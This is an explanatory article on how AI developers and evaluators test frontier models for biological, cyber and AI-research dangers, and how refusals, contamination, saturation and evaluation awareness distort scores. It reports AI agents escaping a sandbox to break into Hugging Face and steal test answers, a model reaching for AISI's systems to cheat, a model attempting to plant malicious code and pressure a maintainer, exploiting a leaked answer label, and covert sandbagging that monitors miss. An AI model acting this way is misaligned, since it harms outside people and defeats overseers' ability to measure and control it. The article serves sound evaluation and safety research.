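| Which mutations appear next in a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the results in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one. The prediction error rises when the model gives a low probability to mutations that then occur. A helpful-only version of Astra got the best score on the last two tests.

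The thresholds for the High level come from scientists who took the tests. For the last three tests in this table, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so these thresholds are mostly informed opinion about what score would matter. Two of the four also have a point of comparison. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on the gene-therapy test, and OpenAI compared the mutation test with a forecast based on mutations that had recurred in other experiments. OpenAI says the thresholds are difficult to set, calls its approach preliminary and expects to change them.

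Anthropic's use of a similar gene-therapy test shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed both versions. Anthropic considers a result notable if a model, using only its own knowledge, beats the standard protein model, which Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI's threshold is about twice the protein model's score, and Astra missed it. But Astra also beat the protein model, so its result would have been notable by a standard like Anthropic's. The two versions differ too much to compare Mythos 5.1 and Astra directly.

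### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold mentions creating a threat but not obtaining or using one.

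CB-2 concerns people who are hard to recruit. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then go from design to deployment without one of the world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic defines several of these terms in footnotes:

- The weapons are those that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.
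- The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.
- The specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's comparison for its High threshold is with the tools of 2021.

The two companies' higher thresholds differ. A model that could run laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated agent from start to finish would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it wouldn't necessarily reach CB-2, which covers only new weapons.

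Anthropic used three automated tests for CB-1. It considers a score above 0.80 notable on the two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the shared virology test, the model scored far above the experts' average. The third test concerns DNA manufacturers' screening. The model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and treats it as though it has.

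High scores had much less influence on the outcome for CB-2. One test, which 57 skilled people have also taken, asks a model to analyse and design RNA sequences. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 75th percentile of the human scores in both analysis and design, and it also passed the gene-therapy test. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. It calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gave more weight to experts who had worked with the model. These experts found that it rarely had original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement.

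Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same verdict on the next model but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. His complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell a careful judgement from a threshold that moves as models improve unless the company says beforehand what evidence would change its verdict. Describing the specialist whom a model would replace still captures the danger better than a test score does.

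### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI's High threshold for AI research is an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, as shown by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would already have happened.

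OpenAI tests for self-improvement with five sets of engineering tasks:

- *Debugging.* The model looks for 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78.05%, or 32 of them, which was below the indicative threshold for High.
- *Chip code.* The model writes low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware and tries to make it run faster without breaking it.
- *Training speed.* The model tries to shorten the training of a small language model on one processor. The score is the share of the original time that it saves, so 0 means no improvement and 1 would mean training in no time at all. The best human solution scores 72.38%.
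- *Improving an existing model.* The model has five hours to make a small open model better at a given task. It scores 0 if the small model doesn't improve, and 1 if it catches up with a version that experts had already trained to follow instructions.
- *Competitions.* The model tackles 72 machine-learning problems, and OpenAI ranks its answers against a set of strong solutions.

The capability threshold describes an effect on a whole company, but most of these tasks take hours or days. OpenAI acknowledges that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate one at the frontier. It expects that debugging may be an early sign of growing research ability, because many debugging tasks require searching through large amounts of information but no new infrastructure.

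Anthropic has largely given up on such tests. Its recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them, so it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. Under its July 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

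"Dramatic" means twice both the rate of progress Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

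Anthropic has clarified this definition twice. In April it explained that readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In July it said that it would not count as dramatic acceleration if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. A company could therefore depend on AI for much of its progress and still be below this part of the threshold. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

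METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and agreed that catastrophe from a model automating research was very unlikely at that point, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. The reviews predate the July wording, but the objection about acceleration still applies to the condition that a model could replace the entire research staff.

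By November the threshold's exact wording mattered. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. With an estimate so close to 2, the decision can depend on whether the factor measures the speedup in researchers' work or in the growth of the models' abilities.

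### Thresholds for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real attacks.

The Critical threshold requires a model to attack harder targets more independently. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

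OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, its staff ask whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. They also look at harmful actions the model takes without being asked.

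Cyber tests can come much closer to the real danger than biology tests, because testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated laboratory and then report the flaws to whoever maintains it. OpenAI used two internal benchmarks and four public ones, including ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges based on known flaws. A model gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target through the intended flaw. OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas or directing its research. Astra developed working attacks on both, which is close to observing the Critical ability directly.

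The wording causes more difficulty here than the proxies do. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems are "many", and testers can disagree about which targets count as hardened. OpenAI's experts described their targets as hardened, whereas Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests of Astra.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought that in practice Anthropic needed to address them.

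### Can a proxy miss the real bottleneck?

If OpenAI is wrong about what stops a novice, its four biology tests measure the wrong thing. The real obstacle might be obtaining materials, planning over many months, or keeping a group together and undetected.

Even if laboratory skill is the right bottleneck, the tests can go wrong. Tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, so a written test covers only what experts managed to write down. The experts also describe each failed experiment clearly, but a novice might not know which details to mention. Anthropic found that users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A novice may therefore get less from a model than its score suggests.

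Some proxies have failed for more technical reasons. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test that uses another model's predictions as the answer key, because a high score might only mean that the tested model has learned to copy the other model's mistakes. Anthropic intends to drop its DNA screening test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The test's automatic grader could reject valid approaches and accept some that would fail.

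Developers can reply that they use several tests with different weaknesses. OpenAI's four tests include published and unpublished protocols, and both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. This variety protects against a flaw in any one test, but all four concern laboratory knowledge, so it helps little if OpenAI has chosen the wrong bottleneck. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work, with and without a model, are better evidence on that point, and OpenAI says such trials may still change its conclusion about Astra.

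Another reply is that a proxy can be useful without resembling the whole task. A model that lacks a skill necessary for an attack can't supply what the attacker needs. For example, OpenAI reasons that because its protein test is more constrained than designing something new, a low score may indicate that the model's more dangerous abilities are limited too. This argument works only if attackers can't do without the skill, and it doesn't help interpret a high score.

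Anthropic went further in October 2024 and stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they may miss emerging risks or be too cautious. Instead, it required a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold. This lets the company include evidence that no test designer foresaw. The drawback, which Mowshowitz identified, is that no particular result has to change the conclusion.

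A proxy's flaws do less harm when a developer treats high scores as a reason to add safeguards. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because of its scores, and if the tests exaggerate the danger, the main harm is extra restrictions on legitimate biologists. The flaws matter much more at the Critical level, where OpenAI used low scores to conclude that stronger safeguards weren't necessary. The Critical thresholds come largely from expert opinion. A workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped OpenAI define five bottlenecks to watch at that level: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four of its current Critical tests measure novel design.

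## Running the tests so that a low score can be trusted

A model may score low, as Astra did on the Critical biology tests, because it lacks the ability, but it may also have refused the questions, run out of time, worked with poor tools or deliberately underperformed. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, so testers have to rule out the other explanations. High scores can mislead too, usually because the model had already seen the answers or found a way around the task.

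### Refusals

An automatic grader marks each refusal as a wrong answer, so better safety training lowers the score even if the model has lost no knowledge.

On Astra's tacit knowledge test, refusals decided whether the score passed the threshold. To reach the 80% threshold, a model needs 48 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra got 38 questions right and 6 wrong. It declined the other 16, either by refusing outright or by leaving the dangerous part out of its answer. The score depends on how testers treat those 16:

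| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Above the 80% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.33% | No |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 | About 86% | Yes |
| Count them as correct | 54 of 60 | 90% | Yes |

OpenAI calls the last figure, the refusal-adjusted score, a conservative upper bound. If Astra had attempted every question, it would have got between 38 and 54 right.

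Leaving out the refusals, as SecureBio does in its own results, means assuming that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. But the questions closest to weapons work are the most likely to be refused, and they may be harder or easier than average.

Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, so it would have needed 10 of the 16 it declined to reach the threshold. Random guesses among four options would have added about 4, for a total of 42, or 70%. Whether Astra could have reached the threshold therefore depends on how much it knows about the material it declined to discuss. Given its score on the questions it answered, it probably knows much of that material, so the raw score is the least plausible of the three scores.

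The adjustment doesn't move Astra across the threshold on any of the other three laboratory tests. The virology score rises to 63.11% and the TroubleshootingBench score to 63.46%, but both were already above their thresholds. The ProtocolQA score rises only to 45.37%, still below its threshold of 54%. ProtocolQA is therefore the more trustworthy low score, because refusals can't explain why it is below the threshold, even on the most generous assumption.

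The adjustment makes it harder to compare models over time. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. A reader who looked only at adjusted scores might mistake more refusals for more knowledge. A model that refused all 60 questions would have a raw score of 0% and an adjusted score of 100%, though the test would have measured none of its knowledge.

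A better remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one for its Critical biology tests because it trains its ordinary models to refuse in many of those areas.

However, the extra training can change more than the model's refusals. On the test of changes to a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On the virus–host test, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. These differences are small and may be noise. OpenAI uses the better of the two results, which is sensible when measuring the model's best performance.

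### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation includes how testers word a prompt and the tools, extra training, time and number of attempts they allow. Testers can't try everything, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI says that more prompting or training, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) could reveal abilities its tests missed.

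A model can fail a test simply because the test ended too soon. OpenAI gave Astra source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents to attack a browser. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so testers who stopped at 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

That first success also slightly overstated what Astra had done. OpenAI's experts found that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

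Long runs are expensive, so developers sometimes shorten them. OpenAI, for example, gave models five hours to improve a small open model in a test that originally allowed ten. Shortening a run is reasonable when the model is likely to succeed anyway, but it makes a low score less trustworthy, because a real research project would give the model weeks.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks, a model gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any one of them succeeds completely. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it could score 20% with one attempt per flaw but about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five.

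Scoring a model on the best of several attempts suits some threats better than others. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked and discard the failures, so one success in five is nearly as good as five in five. A novice in a laboratory may not know which of five answers is right, and could lose weeks on each wrong one. For biology, the average score on a single attempt is probably closer to the help a novice would get.

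A developer can also plot the score against the effort spent on the test. For ExploitGym, OpenAI reports Astra's success rate at different amounts of output. The runs had no time limit, but total output was capped. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a higher cap would probably have raised the score. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached the limit of its ability, although a different method might still raise the score.

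Comparing successive models can reveal a limit in the test. Astra scored 0.528 on the gene-therapy test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, although Astra is stronger in most other areas. This kind of biological prediction may not have improved, or something in the set-up, such as the 5,000 measured examples both models worked from, may be holding them back equally. Testers could find out by supplying more data or better tools and seeing whether the scores then differ.

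No amount of elicitation proves that a model can't do something, so a developer has to decide when to stop. The most defensible point is when more work has stopped helping and the testers have put in at least as much effort as a plausible attacker would. Testers should try harder when a score is just below the threshold than when it is far below it.

### Contaminated tests and leaked answers

A test is contaminated if the model saw the questions, the answers or closely related material during training. The model's score then reflects memory as well as skill.

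Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Researchers had discussed many of these flaws publicly, and OpenAI suspected that this had inflated the score. In one task, Astra received a description of a flaw and failed to build a working attack on it. It then recalled a different flaw and exploited that one instead. The attack worked, but it was poor evidence that Astra could exploit the flaw described in the task.

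OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra took full control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far less output. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Astra can't have memorised those, so they are stronger evidence of skill than its perfect score on the older test. OpenAI relied partly on the new result when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

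The new version has its own weaknesses. It uses only 20 flaws, so each one is worth five percentage points of the score. It will also become outdated, because the next model's training data may well include discussions of the summer's flaws, so developers have to keep replacing tests of this kind.

There are other ways to limit contamination. The reverse-engineering test that OpenAI added for Astra uses 19 privately written programs. One of the Critical biology tests uses a human protein so well studied that a model may already know some of the results. OpenAI gives the model about half of the measurements, asks it to predict the rest, and leaves the best-known variants out of the questions, so anything the model might have memorised helps it little.

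Whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out matters more for some threats than for others. A remembered laboratory fix helps a novice make a known pathogen as much as one the model worked out, so recall is part of the danger at OpenAI's High threshold in biology. The Critical threshold covers new pathogens, and a model that only remembers answers would look more dangerous there than it is.

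An answer can also leak from the test itself. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, each question offers five candidate proteins, and the model has to pick those that bind to a target. Exactly one does, but the instructions don't give the number. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a label in the test's software that contained the phrase "single_true".

The leak made the answer much easier to guess. Five candidates can form 31 different non-empty sets, so if the test gives credit only for the exact set, a random guess has about a 3% chance of success. A model that knows exactly one candidate is correct can guess without knowing any biology and have a 20% chance, two-thirds of the 30% threshold.

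The final version of Astra scored 0.0% on this test, and its predecessor scored 7.6%. Naming one protein per question at random would have given a score of about 20%, so the zero probably has more to do with how Astra answered than with its knowledge. The test may therefore have understated the ability of the final version and overstated that of some others.

OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts of the model's work. The scores alone would not have revealed it. Reading transcripts is slow, so developers also use other models to check for cheating. In OpenAI's small-model training test, a second model looks for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data, and sets the score to zero if it finds one.

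Such checks miss some problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds. A configuration error had made the task in one of its cyber tests impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

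### Faulty and saturated tests

Errors in a test can limit the highest possible score. If a fifth of the questions can't be solved, even a perfect model scores 80%, so no model can reach a threshold of 85%. OpenAI dropped one of its tests of AI research partly because some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions.

Grading errors can also make scores too low. In a public test called SEC-bench Pro, models look for flaws in browser software, and the grader is meant to identify which flaw a model has triggered. OpenAI found that the grader's mistakes in doing this limited how high a model could score. The company added an agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant code stops the attack.

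A test is saturated when models score so close to its practical maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired two cyber tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of its four laboratory tests for biology, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. The practical maximum can be far below 100% if the remaining questions are ambiguous, have faulty answers or draw refusals, so Astra's raw score of 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench does not rule out saturation.

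A high score on a saturated test is still evidence that a model has the ability the test measures, so Astra's high scores in biology should count even though the tests have become easy for it. But a test that every recent model passes can't be used to tell how fast models are improving beyond it, towards the next threshold.

Replacing tests also has drawbacks. It breaks the trend in scores from one model to the next, and a developer could use saturation as an excuse to drop a test with an awkward result. OpenAI reported results from its two retired Critical biology tests one last time and explained what was wrong with them, which makes it easier to check whether it had a good reason to drop them. For its machine-learning competitions, it kept the most informative problems and replaced the others with ones from 2025 and 2026. Cyber tests are fairly easy to renew because researchers disclose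 new flaws every month, but a new biology test may need months of laboratory work.

### When a model notices the test

A model may recognise that it is in a test, and it may underperform on purpose. Testers can miss both.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does little harm to a capability test on its own. Students know when they are sitting an exam and still try to do well. The score becomes misleading if the model also has some reason to do badly. Awareness matters more in tests of propensity, which measure how a model tends to behave. OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded.

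Recent figures on this recognition, usually called evaluation awareness, come from AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December, and *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives AISI's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026), gives Anthropic's own figure for the same model. OpenAI published two figures for Astra, one of them from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

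| Model | Setting | What counted as awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | An AISI test before release | The model considered whether it was in a test | 96% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits of behaviour | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, at the highest reasoning effort | The model mentioned it in its reasoning | 50.6% of samples |
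| GPT-6 Astra | A simulation of coding work at OpenAI | The model's reasoning showed it | 9.6% of tasks |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the settings and definitions differ too much. For example, a contrived scenario is easier to recognise as a test than a copy of ordinary office work. Comparisons within one method are more useful, and they show the rates rising. On Anthropic's measure, the three earlier models scored between 32% and 36%. In OpenAI's simulation, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.8%. Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at its second effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort.

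Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested can badly understate how often it recognizes a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who had relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling. Anthropic's newer measure avoids part of this problem by examining the model's internal activity.

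How often a model thinks about being tested also doesn't show how much this affects its behaviour. cheema argues, fairly, that Anthropic gives little idea of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model could think about tests in 96% of runs and act exactly as it otherwise would, or it could do so in 5% of runs and change its behaviour every time.

OpenAI made a partial check of this kind. In its simulation, Astra's actions drew 53% fewer serious warnings from a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness, Astra's actions drew about 57% fewer. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, but the check couldn't detect awareness they didn't express.

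After tests in which it told Astra to do badly on purpose, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model underperforming covertly. This finding concerns what Astra can do when instructed, and is not evidence that Astra held back in biology. But it does mean that OpenAI can't cite a lack of warnings from its monitors as proof that Astra tried its best.

Underperformance may get harder to detect. Testers look for it partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

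Developers can still make a low score more credible, for example by comparing the model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that need similar skills. If a model designs harmless proteins well but does badly, for no clear reason, on a closely related task obviously connected to weapons, testers should suspect the score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of weapons risks. This placement is useful because readers can consider the problem alongside the scores it might affect.

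### Keeping the test itself safe

In July 2026, during a test of cyber ability, two OpenAI models working as agents escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The sandbox was meant to be isolated from the internet and from the rest of the company.

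The agents were trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym. They went to Hugging Face to steal the solutions, as Willison explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

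There had been warnings in May, when OpenAI's agents used an internal system to communicate with one another in ways the company didn't expect, and in early July, when they compromised the same system and caused an outage. A test team that sees agents behave strangely inside a sandbox has reason to stop and investigate, even if nothing has left it yet.

OpenAI also concluded that the system-level guardrails in its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Testers need to remove refusals to measure a model's true ability, but they can keep the monitoring that detects and stops actions outside the test, because it barely affects a legitimate score.

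Other testers have had similar failures. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access and found no other cases as severe.

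In AISI's incident, also in July, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so there was no escape. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

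When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would suffer. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real.

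AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by October AISI had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, and could resume most of its work. Its guiding principle is that the environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

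Containment can make tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that can't look anything up may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym entirely offline. That is the right choice after what happened in July, but testers should treat the restriction as one more reason to consider the score a lower bound.

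Checking that a task is solvable makes testing safer as well as more accurate. The hardest ExploitGym problems were central to the Hugging Face incident, and the most persistent cheating AISI found was on an impossible task. OpenAI has since built a test around this pattern. It gives a model some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and plants a tempting shortcut in surrounding systems that the model isn't permitted to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, though OpenAI warns that a test with two planted targets is limited evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

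## Trials with people and testing by outside organisations

When an experiment fails, a person has to notice what went wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one by hand. Automated tests leave these steps out, but uplift trials include them by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources.

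### How an uplift trial works

The participants should resemble the attacker in the threat model. If the threat is a novice with a science degree, a trial on professional virologists does not test that threat. The organisers assign people to groups at random, so that any differences in skill and motivation between the groups are due only to chance.

What a trial measures depends on its control group. If the control group has the internet but no AI, the trial measures everything AI contributes, which suits thresholds that compare a model with the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023. If the control group has last year's model, the trial measures what the new one adds. A new model could show a large effect in the first kind of trial and almost none in the second.

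The task is again a proxy, either a written plan or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Graders score the results against criteria fixed in advance, ideally without knowing which participants had access to the model.

Uplift can be expressed as a ratio or a difference. If 5 in 100 people succeed without the model and 10 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 5 percentage points. A ratio can sound alarming even when success is very rare. If 1 person in 10,000 would succeed unaided, a tenfold uplift means that 10 in 10,000 would succeed with the model. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra attacks would succeed, though that number also depends on how many people try.

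### Anthropic's trials of written plans

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports two trials with biologists, all of whom had PhD-level training but no experience with bioweapons or biodefence.

In the virology protocol trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was a difficult one, but scientists had already published a method. Graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic decided the result would be notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

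| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone with tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but still fell well short of the notable level. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best from the Opus 4.6 group.

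A procedure with two critical failures fails just as one with six does, so a lower average number of critical failures doesn't mean that anyone came closer to succeeding without further help. A knowledgeable collaborator would, however, have fewer failures to fix.

The groups were small, and their conditions differed. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the two later groups had three days. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using Opus 4.5, which suggests that a difference of about one error could come from chance or the timetable. The gap of 2.3 errors between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is more convincing, but with groups of 10 and 12 people it is still a rough estimate.

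The last two rows show that Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a trained biologist. With five runs this is only a hint, but if the result holds up, developers could have the model do the task alone and learn much of what they would learn from a written trial, at far lower cost.

Anthropic uses this trial as evidence about known weapons. Its threshold for those weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, but the participants knew much more than that. A novice would probably write a worse protocol but might also gain more from the model, and a trial without novices can't show which effect is larger.

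In the catastrophic biology scenario trial, which concerned new weapons, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Several outside experts graded each plan independently. A single plan would have counted as notable if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it and that someone could credibly carry it out, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models.

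No plan met that standard. Even the best had technical gaps, and graders sometimes saw the model elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The graders judged the results to be similar to those of earlier models.

Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the estimate of uplift comes from the graders' opinion of how much the model helped. Ten people is also a small sample for ruling out something rare. If one user in ten could produce a dangerous plan with the model's help, a trial with ten participants would include no such user about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

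Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to work with the model and rate it. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided to treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help with known weapons. For new weapons, it required a 4 from at least a third of the experts.

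Several of these experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Unlike expert ratings, a trial with an objective outcome can settle that kind of doubt.

### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

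Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked, and assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

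The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI, but it could not rule out that AI makes people up to about two and a half times as likely to complete all three tasks.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded in either group. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, roughly three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6%.

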